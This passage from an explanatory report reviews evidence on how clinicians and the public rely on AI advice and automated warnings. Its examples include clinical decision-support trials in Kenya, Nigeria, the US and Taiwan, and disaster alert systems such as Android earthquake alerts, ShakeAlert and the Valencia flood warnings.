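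AI can still be worth using if skills do fade. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the detection rate by about nine points in one and 14 in the other. If a hospital gained nine points with AI and lost six without it, its average detection rate would rise if it used AI in more than 40% of examinations, but the whole loss would fall on the patients examined without AI.

Fading skills would also weaken the argument that a person can catch the software's errors. A safety case that relies on a doctor noticing what the AI misses needs to show that the doctor can still notice it after a year of using the software. The simplest way is to measure doctors' performance without the software before the hospital introduces it, and again at intervals afterwards under similar conditions. The hospital also needs a plan for outages, when it would depend entirely on the doctors' own skills.

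### Rejecting good advice

People can also rely on software too little. In Kenya, clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan in 420 visits, although the AI had given helpful guidance in 362 of them. That is more than five times the number of visits in which harmful advice reached the notes. A later randomised trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found that clinicians rejected the advice behind 23% of the red alerts that experts reviewed, even though the experts rated 92% of that advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so.

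Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is much better than they are. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that some physicians stuck to their first impression or asked poor questions, but they didn't test either explanation.

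*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. These losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

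This makes sense if people judge advice fairly well on matters they understand and poorly on matters where they most need help. The results don't show that a hospital should remove the person whenever the AI scores higher, because the experiments measured average performance on set tasks and predate today's models, and a person may still prevent a rare disaster that barely affects an average. But a developer can't assume that a clinician using the AI will have the strengths of both.

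Reliance also varies widely between groups. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, and contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI of any quality. The mostly nurse group trusted the incorrect recommendations less than the correct ones, but still often accepted them. A survey showing that staff are suitably sceptical therefore can't replace counting how many incorrect recommendations they accept.

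Trust can also change quickly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw the AI make errors, even though it was performing within the expected range. A clinical unit that relies too much on its software in the first month might rely on it too little by the second.

### Testing a remedy

A remedy for over-reliance can easily make people reject good advice as well. Suppose software gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, and the hospital starts warning staff about its mistakes:

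| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice accepted** | 720 of 900 | 630 of 900 |
| **Wrong advice accepted** | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The warning cut the number of wrong recommendations that staff accepted by a third, or 20, but it also led them to reject 90 more correct ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 4.5 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Any trial of a remedy should report both kinds of error.

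**Confidence signals.** Software can show a confidence level with each recommendation, so that people know which ones to check. This works only if the wrong recommendations tend to come with low confidence. Suppose that, without confidence labels, staff accept 60 of every 100 wrong recommendations. With labels, they accept 30% of the wrong ones marked "doubtful" and 75% of those marked "confident". If the software marks 70 of the 100 as doubtful, staff accept about 44. If it marks only 20 as doubtful, they accept 66, more than without labels.

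A developer should therefore report how confident the software is when it is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear effect from displaying the AI's confidence across the experiments they pooled, which could be because the signals varied in quality. Confidence labels also don't help when the software gives no warning, unless it can report that it lacks the data to judge a patient.

**Explanations.** Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase trust in the AI, including trust in its incorrect recommendations. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the American exemption for decision-support software, that professionals who can see the basis for a recommendation can review it independently.

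Part of the problem is that software often generates its explanation after the recommendation, and the explanation only approximates how the software reached it. Sánchez notes that different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction. He also suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps most where its output is easy to check. A doctor can inspect a highlighted spot on a video in a second or two, but checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis takes almost as much work as making the diagnosis. If he is right, a sepsis alert should show the blood pressure readings that triggered it, with times, instead of a paragraph of reasoning.

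**Training and warnings.** The 20-hour course did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but there was no untrained group to compare them with. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild message about the drawbacks of a computer aid had no effect on over-reliance, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced it, including when cancers were rarer. The experiments were short, and staff on a ward might get used to the warning, so a hospital would have to check whether the effect lasted.

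**Recording one's own judgement first.** Reaching a view before seeing the software's output probably helps, but it does not fully protect people from the software's errors. In the X-ray study, people gave their own answers first, and wrong feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points. Alberdi and colleagues told readers to look at the films before the aid's marks, but the readers still did badly on the cancers the aid had not marked. Asking people to look first may not be enough, because nobody can tell whether they did.

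Having staff write down a first judgement before they see the software's answer also lets the hospital count how often the software changes a right decision into a wrong one, and how often it does the reverse. This may matter more than the direct effect of writing the judgement down. The hospital can collect these counts during ordinary work without planting any errors, and few other measures provide them for real patients. However, writing down the judgement takes time, and staff in a hurry may enter anything that lets them see the software's answer.

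The method works better for a diagnosis or a scan than for an alert, because an alert arrives without notice. A ward could adapt it by having staff record at fixed times which patients worry them, before they look at the software's scores. The intensive-care unit in Philadelphia already does something similar when its staff discuss high-risk children twice a day. A child on that list should stay on it until a clinician decides otherwise, even if the software never gives a warning.

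## Does the advice improve what happens to people?

A patient may do no better even when staff read a correct warning, believe it and act on it. The staff may have already noticed the problem. The warning may lead to another blood test or a fuller note but the same treatment, or to a treatment that doesn't work. Researchers have to compare outcomes with and without the advice to find out whether it helps patients.

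Showing that advice improves outcomes often takes a very large trial, because the software misses some mistakes, clinicians don't act on every warning, and some corrections don't help. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic get worse after their visit, and a better decision could have prevented ten of those cases. If the software spots six of the ten mistakes, clinicians correct three of them, and the correction works half the time, the software prevents 1.5 bad outcomes per 1,000 visits, lowering the rate from 2% to 1.85%. A trial would need about 130,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change that small.

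### The Kenyan trial

A randomised trial tested a language model in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, all in the network covered by the earlier review of harmful advice. Between April and July 2025, researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 without it. The tool used GPT-4o to check notes as the officer entered them, and showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. Officers received the advice without asking for it and could ignore it.

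*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in judged each reported event.

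The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main analysis covered 9,347. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer didn't. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), but they could be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

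Officers with the AI wrote better notes. A panel that reviewed 2,000 visits rated them higher on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, with an odds ratio of about 1.7 for each. But these officers prescribed antibiotics for fever about as often as officers without the AI, and they were no more likely to diagnose or treat high blood pressure. The tool cost about four US cents per patient, while average spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. A clinic might reasonably keep it for the notes and the savings, but couldn't claim in a safety case that patients were healthier.

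Much of the potential benefit was probably lost because officers often didn't fully follow the advice. Experts rated 92% of the 1,000 red alerts they reviewed as at least mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 195 fully and 573 partly. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Officers rejected the advice outright in only 232, so many of the unjustified responses must have been cases where they followed it in part. Only 82 of the reviewed alerts fell short of "mostly safe and appropriate", so among these alerts there was much more room to improve the officers' responses than the advice, even though newer models may well give better advice than GPT-4o.

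### How 2.2% can be better than 2.0%

It seems odd that more patients failed treatment with the AI while the adjusted ratio favours it. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics with different failure rates. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic with sicker patients** | 75 of 2,500 fail (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 fail (4.0%) |
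| **Clinic with healthier patients** | 12 of 1,500 fail (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 fail (1.0%) |
| **Both clinics** | 87 of 4,000 fail (2.2%) | 85 of 4,000 fail (2.1%) |

Patients do better with the AI in each clinic, but the AI group has a higher overall failure rate because it has more patients from the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The Kenyan groups were uneven. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, and clinics averaged only six or seven officers, so most of a clinic's officers could land in the same group by chance. The busiest clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the non-AI group. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the AI and only 24 saw one without it.

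The adjusted ratio is the better estimate because it accounts for these differences, though it relies on a statistical model. The model's estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these aren't 14 separate confirmations, because this type of model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them. A safety case should report both the raw rates and the adjusted ratio, and explain why they differ.

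### Better plans on paper

A study in Nigeria gives reason for caution about the improvement in the Kenyan notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues asked 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano to draft a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments and revise the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so the AI's advice did not affect anyone's care. Afterwards, the physician rated both plans without being told which was which.

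The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients after seeing the advice, and in 95% of cases said that the AI helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw little improvement, finding errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell from 38% to 36%, while tests that the physicians considered unhelpful rose from eight to ten per 100 patients.

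The AI's comments also didn't significantly improve detection of malaria, anaemia or urinary infection. To measure this, the researchers offered tests for all three to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The comments led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests, of which one was positive (about 4%), compared with 11% in the researchers' own screening. They also led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative.

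Academic physicians who only read the notes saw a larger benefit from the AI. Abaluck and colleagues gave them the records of 59 patients, chosen because the treating physician had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large change in the revised one. By the academics' ratings, the AI reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. By the treating physicians' ratings, the reduction for the same patients was four points, which could be chance.

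Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure. The academics may have been right that treating it would prevent later illness, or the treating physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to benefit. The study can't show which explanation is right. The Kenyan panel also judged plans from written records, so its higher ratings may partly reflect better documentation rather than better care.

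The Nigerian study also measured how well people filter advice. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer. Choosing at random would have given about 53%, so their judgement added only five percentage points. This comparison assumes that the physician's plan was right, and another language model sorted the suggestions. Even so, the result is poor support for a safety case that relies on the user to reject bad advice.

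### Fewer deaths in hospitals

Some hospital studies have more encouraging results. CONCERN, a warning system tested at four American hospitals, relies on nurses taking more readings and writing more notes when a patient worries them. Software turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, visible to every nurse and doctor on the team. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) analyses 60,893 admissions to 74 hospital units, which were randomly assigned to show the icon or not.

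The group with the icon had 181 deaths and the other had 265. NEJM Clinician gives the rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The adjusted risk of death was 36% lower with the icon, and the risk of an unexpected transfer to intensive care was 25% higher, which would make sense if staff were acting sooner.

These figures don't include every death. The analysis stopped at a patient's first serious event, so it didn't count the death of a patient who had already developed sepsis or moved unexpectedly to intensive care. An alert that sends more people to intensive care could therefore seem to prevent more deaths than it does. At the other group's rates, the group with the icon would have had about 314 deaths and 447 unexpected transfers to intensive care, instead of 181 and 505. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in an uncounted death, they would explain less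 than half of the 133-death difference. The benefit is probably real, but a comparison of all deaths in hospital would be more convincing.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial in Taiwan with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. The software read patients' electrocardiograms and warned physicians about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' risk of death over time, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99. The upper end is just below 1, the value that would mean no effect.

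Two findings within the trial make the reduction more believable. It occurred mainly among patients whose recordings the software rated high-risk, who are the patients an effective alert should help. These patients also received more intensive care than similar patients in the other group. The researchers still don't know exactly which treatments made the difference.

The New Jersey study had a much weaker design. Eleven hospitals began automatically alerting their rapid response teams, the critical-care staff who go to deteriorating patients on ordinary wards, whenever Epic's deterioration index reached its highest level. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of these patients' hospital stays that involved a call to the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to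 intensive care did not rise.

Nobody randomised the patients or hospitals, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the fall. The raw figures imply 24% lower odds of death, but the researchers found 18% after adjusting for differences in risk between patients, and there may be other differences they couldn't measure. The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts to the electronic record, so the study can't show how much the alert itself contributed. In the Rutgers Health statement *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the study's senior author credited the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm", which is plausible.

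A hospital that can't randomise can compare patients who score just above the alert threshold with those who score just below it. This is better than comparing two periods because the groups should be very similar, except that only the first triggers an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method for the same Epic index on four wards. The method estimates the alert's effect only for patients near the threshold, who are not the sickest.

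### Alerts that changed little

Research on kidney alerts shows how much study design can matter. The alert software uses a simple rule, warning staff that the kidneys may be failing if a blood marker called creatinine rises quickly. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that patients did better with the alerts in seven of ten non-randomised studies. Three randomised trials were less favourable and raised the possibility of harm in some groups. The New Jersey result deserves some caution for the same reason.

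In the best-known of these trials, published in 2021, Wilson and colleagues randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals affiliated with Yale. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* reports that 21.3% of patients in the alert group died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of the other patients. The alerts led to a few more urine and blood tests and better records of the kidney injury, according to Physician's Weekly, but these don't treat the kidneys.

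At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% without one. This difference is worrying, and it doesn't show in the average across all six hospitals. It is hard to see how such small changes in care could cause seven extra deaths per 100 patients, and a difference at two of six hospitals could be chance. In an earlier trial by Wilson and colleagues, the worrying result was in surgical patients, who received more dialysis with the alerts. The two trials found possible harm in different groups, so they don't confirm each other, but a non-teaching hospital would still be unwise to rely on the overall average.

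Later work suggests that kidney alerts have more effect when they recommend a specific change in care. Wilson's team tested alerts for patients taking drugs that could harm their kidneys. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler) reports that clinicians stopped more of these drugs with alerts in a trial of more than 5,000 patients, but outcomes improved only in a subgroup. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found less worsening of kidney injury with alerts but no reduction in deaths.

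Good predictions haven't been enough to improve outcomes on hospital wards either. In a 2013 trial with 19,116 patients, summarised in *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, Bailey and colleagues sent deterioration alerts to the nurse manager. The alerts were highly specific, meaning that patients who neither died nor were transferred to intensive care rarely triggered one. But sending them did not change how many of the flagged patients died or were transferred.

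### What separates success from failure

| Advice | Comparison | Who received it | Result for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Consult, Kenya** | Randomised clinicians | Clinician writing the notes | No clear change in treatment failure |
| **CONCERN, US** | Randomised hospital units | The patient's whole team | Fewer deaths, more transfers to intensive care |
| **Heart alert, Taiwan** | Randomised trial | Physicians | Fewer deaths within 90 days |
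| **Kidney alert, US, 2021** | Randomised trial | Clinicians treating the patient | No overall change, possible harm at two hospitals |
| **Ward alert, US, 2013** | Randomised trial | Nurse manager | No change in deaths or transfers |
| **Epic index, New Jersey** | Before and after | Rapid response team | Fewer deaths |

A dedicated responder does not seem essential, because CONCERN worked even though it only added a passive icon to a list and its hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help. Still, it may help to alert someone who can act immediately. The New Jersey system deliberately chose its rapid response teams over bedside nurses, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and the nurse manager in the 2013 trial may have been too far from the patient's treatment.

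Whether the advice gives people new information explains the results somewhat better. CONCERN alerts doctors to nurses' worries, which they might not otherwise know about, and the Taiwanese software detects a risk that a physician might not see in the recording. A kidney alert mostly repeats a blood result already in the chart, and AI Consult's comments are based only on what the officer has written down. Abaluck and colleagues tested this last limitation by giving their model the physician's observations instead of the health worker's. Its laboratory test suggestions moved closer to the physician's choices, but its drug suggestions did not clearly improve, so missing information is only part of the problem.

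The warning must also lead to something that helps. Patients in Taiwan received more intensive care after the alerts, and more patients were moved to intensive care with CONCERN, but the first kidney alerts mainly led to tests and paperwork. This need for a helpful response is the more useful lesson for a safety case, because a hospital can write down in advance what staff should do after an alert and check that evidence supports the treatment.

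These explanations were proposed after the results were known, and they rest on a handful of trials that differ in many other ways. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomised trials of systems for spotting deterioration, but could pool only six for its main analysis of deaths. For alerts based on predictive models, the odds ratio for death was 1.22 (95% interval 0.61 to 2.31), which is compatible with a large benefit or serious harm. One of the pooled trials, *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014), sent its alerts to a rapid response team, but it had only 571 patients.

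Yin and colleagues left CONCERN out of their main analysis because it included intensive-care units. They also cite a correction to its published results, which put hospital stays at about 4% shorter with the icon, compared with 11% in the preprint.

Even a randomised trial can give biased results if staff don't keep to the assigned groups. Yin and colleagues describe a trial in which clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into beds with the risk display switched on, and they rate it at high risk of bias. They conclude that the response to an alert may matter as much as the type of algorithm, but no trial in their review tested this directly. A hospital could test it by using the same alert on every ward and randomising the response, for instance whether the alert goes to the patient's own nurse or to a response team.

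### What "no safety signal" can establish

The Kenyan researchers found no sign that the AI had caused serious harm. To show that a system is safe enough, a trial needs to rule out harm above a certain limit, which the researchers should set before they see the results. This is called a non-inferiority trial, and the limit is its margin.

In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, the researchers agreed to accept the AI if it raised the rate of interval cancers, those found between screening rounds, by less than 20%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed because the top of that interval is below the limit of 1.20.

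AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* overstates the trial's result. The best estimate is 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. It is this wide because there were only about 175 interval cancers among the almost 106,000 women in the trial. There was better evidence that screening with the AI caught more cancers. Its sensitivity was 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for the standard method, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

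In MASAI, the AI advised readers and also determined how many of them examined each woman's images. It scored the images from 1 to 10, and only women whose images scored 10 had two readers instead of one. The result therefore supports the whole arrangement, including the removal of the second reader for most women. A clinic that used the same software differently couldn't rely on that result. The 20% margin is also a value judgement, because an increase of that size over the standard method's rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women would mean about 35 more per 100,000.

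The Kenyan trial had no such margin, but its adjusted interval for treatment failure reaches only 8% higher odds, so a large increase in common problems is unlikely if the adjustment is sound. The results are less certain for serious events. Seventeen patients in the group without the AI died or went to hospital, compared with 14 in the AI group. The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the AI could have cut these events by more than two thirds or nearly doubled them. An analysis done after the trial began suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

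The trial's reviewers also judged that the AI had caused none of the serious events. When none of n patients has a certain kind of event, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3 ÷ n. For the 4,693 patients in the AI group, that is about one in 1,560, so the trial's count of zero is consistent with up to about 640 serious events caused by the AI per million visits. The limit should be a little higher, because patients who saw the same officer are not fully independent of one another.

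The rule also assumes that reviewers would recognise harm from the AI. They might if an officer had copied a dangerous dose from a red alert. But if the AI shows green for a child with early meningitis and the officer relaxes, the record looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. The 1,000 alerts the experts reviewed were all red, so the review couldn't show how often green was wrong. Comparing the rates of serious events between the two groups is a more reliable way to detect this kind of harm than judging each case, but the Kenyan trial was too small for that comparison to be informative.

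## What do public disaster warnings show about false and missed alarms?

Agencies have warned the public about tornadoes, floods and earthquakes for decades, so researchers have far more real emergencies to study than hospital trials can provide. Unlike a clinical alert, a public warning reaches thousands or millions of people at once, most of them untrained. They have between a few seconds and a few hours to act, and nobody to ask whether the warning is right.

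Members of the public also receive very few disaster warnings. Google expects to send its most urgent earthquake alert to a typical user once every few years, while a nurse may get ten alerts in a shift. False alarms can therefore damage the public's trust without overloading anyone, so disaster warnings are a good place to look for the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory.

### Do false alarms cost lives?

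About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tested whether tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, using data from 1986 to 2004. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more.

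This evidence is strong in one respect because it is based on casualties, not on what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter didn't observe anyone ignoring a warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways their statistical model missed, such as how easily people can reach a shelter.

Survey results are more mixed. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found no such link. Respondents who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

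This may be partly because people don't know how often warnings are false. In both surveys, residents' estimates were unrelated to the real ratio in their county. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. The weather service counts a warning as false if nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area during the warned period. A resident whose fence blew down, or who heard that a tornado had hit the next town, may think the same warning was sensible.

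The size of the warned area matters too. Suppose a warning covers a county of 100,000 people and a tornado hits the homes of 500. The weather service records a correct warning, but 99,500 of the people warned saw no tornado. If the warning had covered only the quarter of the county in the storm's path, 24,500 people would have been warned and seen no tornado. The weather service stopped warning whole counties in 2007 and now draws a smaller area around each storm. All of Simmons and Sutter's data come from before the change, so false alarms may do less damage now.

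False alarms probably make some people less likely to respond, but the effect looks too small to justify withholding warnings. After the weather service installed Doppler radar, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, and expected deaths per tornado fell by 45%, even though most warnings were still false.

### How Android phones detect an earthquake

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts is a fully automatic system, and its developers have published unusually detailed results. It works in four steps:

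1. A phone that is lying still registers a sudden jump in acceleration and sends Google's servers the reading and a rough location.
2. The servers look for an earthquake that would explain when and where many phones registered shaking.
3. Once the match is good enough, they estimate the earthquake's position, starting time and magnitude.
4. They work out how strong the shaking will be in each area and send the matching alert to phones there.

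The original system had two alert levels, both for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more. Google has since added a level between them, according to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026).

| | BeAware | TakeAction |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected shaking** | Weak or light | Moderate to extreme |
| **On the phone** | An ordinary notification, which respects Do Not Disturb | A full-screen warning with a loud alarm, which overrides Do Not Disturb |
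| **How often a user gets one** | A few times a year | Once every few years |

Stogaitis and colleagues report that the system detected 11,231 earthquakes from April 2021 to March 2024. Automatic comparison with conventional catalogues confirmed 85% of them, and the researchers reviewed the rest. The system sent alerts for 1,279 events, of which only three were false. Thunderstorms caused two, and an unrelated mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third.

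That is one false alert in 426, but many users got the alert after the shaking had started. Among the 1.5 million people who answered a survey after an alert, 85% had felt shaking. 36% said the alert came before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that 79% of those who felt no shaking still found the alert very helpful.

Google's Mostafa Mousavi acknowledges in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026) that the survey reaches only people who received an alert. Its results therefore leave out anyone the system failed to warn.

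### The earthquake that counted as a success

On 6 February 2023, a magnitude-7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Türkiye at 4:17 in the morning. The Android system detected it but never estimated its magnitude above 4.9, which corresponds to about 22,000 times less energy. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, ten million people could have received a TakeAction alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning, but the system sent 469. Another half a million people got a BeAware alert, which would not have woken anyone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb. That earthquake and a second one later in the day killed more than 55,000 people.

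This was the system's worst failure, but it counts as a success by the measures in the previous section, because the earthquake was real, the system detected it, and alerts went out. Its magnitude is the upper end of the range that Stogaitis and colleagues report. A safety case based only on detections and false alerts would therefore have left the failure out.

Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports three changes Google made to the system. It now updates its estimates for 30 seconds instead of ten. It is more selective about which phones it uses, because some had registered the shaking late. BeAware alerts no longer make phones vibrate, so a phone that has received one can keep measuring the earthquake.

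When Google replayed the earthquake with the new software, the system sent ten million TakeAction alerts. This is weak evidence, because the developers had designed the changes with that earthquake in mind. Even then, the first magnitude estimate was 4.6, and the estimate took 24 seconds to reach 7.4. The damaging waves would have travelled almost 80 kilometres by that time, so many people near the epicentre would probably have had little or no warning of severe shaking.

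Venezuela provided a better test in June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck 39 seconds apart. The country has no warning system of its own. Google's system sent alerts to 11.4 million people, including nearly 1.4 million TakeAction alerts, a large improvement on 469. These counts don't show how many people who faced strong shaking got a milder alert or none. At least 3,800 people died, according to BGS's *Venezuela* (2026), and The Next Web said it was too soon to tell whether the alerts had saved lives. PhoneArena reports that many people had never seen such an alert and weren't sure what it meant.

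Early estimates can also be far too high. In August 2026, a research institute in Chengdu issued an alert for a magnitude-7.7 earthquake five seconds after one of magnitude 4.7 began. Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 3.7 within two more seconds, but the alert had already caused some panic. Waiting those two seconds would have prevented the panic, but in a real magnitude-7.7 earthquake it would have shortened everyone's warning by the same amount.

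### ShakeAlert's false alarm

In December 2025, ShakeAlert sent an alert for a non-existent earthquake near Carson City. This was its first false alarm since public alerts began in 2019. ShakeAlert had sent more than 170 alerts by then, according to The Washington Times (2025).

FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) explains that the system is supposed to guard against faulty instruments by requiring at least four sensors to agree. Five agreed that morning, but USGS found that three of the false readings came from malfunctioning communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth from a broken seismometer and the fifth from local noise. Because the first three shared a cause, they amounted to one piece of evidence, and without them the system would have had only two of the four sensors it required.

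Staff were on watch and soon removed the earthquake from the USGS website, but the alerts had already reached phones as far away as San Francisco. People can correct a false alert from this kind of system, but they are too slow to stop it from being sent.

*After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that ShakeAlert temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations during the investigation. In January, USGS said it was working to change how the software recognises false triggers while keeping alerts extremely fast. In March, the agency's automated detection system listed several more earthquakes in northern California that had not happened (SFist, 2026). Their supposed magnitudes, 3.2 to 3.8, were too low to trigger phone alerts.

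Californians are much more likely to get an alert for a real earthquake that they barely notice. In June 2026, well over a million people received one for a magnitude-5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County, and most of those in the San Francisco Bay Area felt nothing. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) attributes this to a decision to alert anyone who might feel even weak shaking. A year earlier, 6.8 million Android alerts went out for an earthquake near Julian that did little or no damage. Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) treats those alerts as useful practice for the public. Apple's newer alerts have a higher threshold, requiring a magnitude of at least 5.0 and light shaking.

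### Late warnings

In the Valencia floods of 29 October 2024, the forecast was available but the phone alert came too late. Spain's weather agency had issued its most serious warning hours earlier. According to Ara, an official testified that the question of a phone alert came up twice before 6 pm and that a draft was ready by 5:45. Safe Communities Portugal reports that water was entering houses by about 6:30 and that most of the victims disappeared between 7 and 8 pm. The regional government sent the alert at 8:11. The draft had included advice to move to higher floors, but the first message left this out.

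The floods killed 230 people. The investigating judge concluded that the property damage was unavoidable but the deaths were not, according to The Olive Press (2025). AFP's *Spanish judge moves to try ex-govt leader over deadly 2024 floods* (2026) reports that the judge has since moved to try the former regional president for negligence.

Under the cost rule, an alert that asks people to spend an evening upstairs is worth sending even if a flood is fairly unlikely. Valencia's authorities seem to have learned this. When the weather agency issued another red warning in September 2025, they sent the phone alert soon after, before the storm arrived.

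AI now supplies some of the forecasts behind official warnings. The European weather centre ECMWF put an AI model into operation in February 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consulted one from Google DeepMind during that year's hurricane season. The American weather agency NOAA began running its own AI models that December. These systems advise the forecasters and officials who decide whether to warn the public. A better forecast can give them more time, but it would have made little difference in Valencia, where officials already had a red warning.

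### False reassurance

Small tremors had shaken L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months when a government commission met on 31 March 2009 to assess the risk. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, told the public that the tremors posed no danger. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors said the reassurance had persuaded residents to sleep indoors that night, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*.

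In 2012, a court sentenced De Bernardinis and six scientists to six years in prison for manslaughter. Eos gives the charges as inadequate risk assessment and false reassurance, linked to 29 of the deaths, although people often describe the sentences as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* and Physics World report that it cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years and upheld his conviction over 13 deaths. Italy's supreme court confirmed both outcomes in November 2015.

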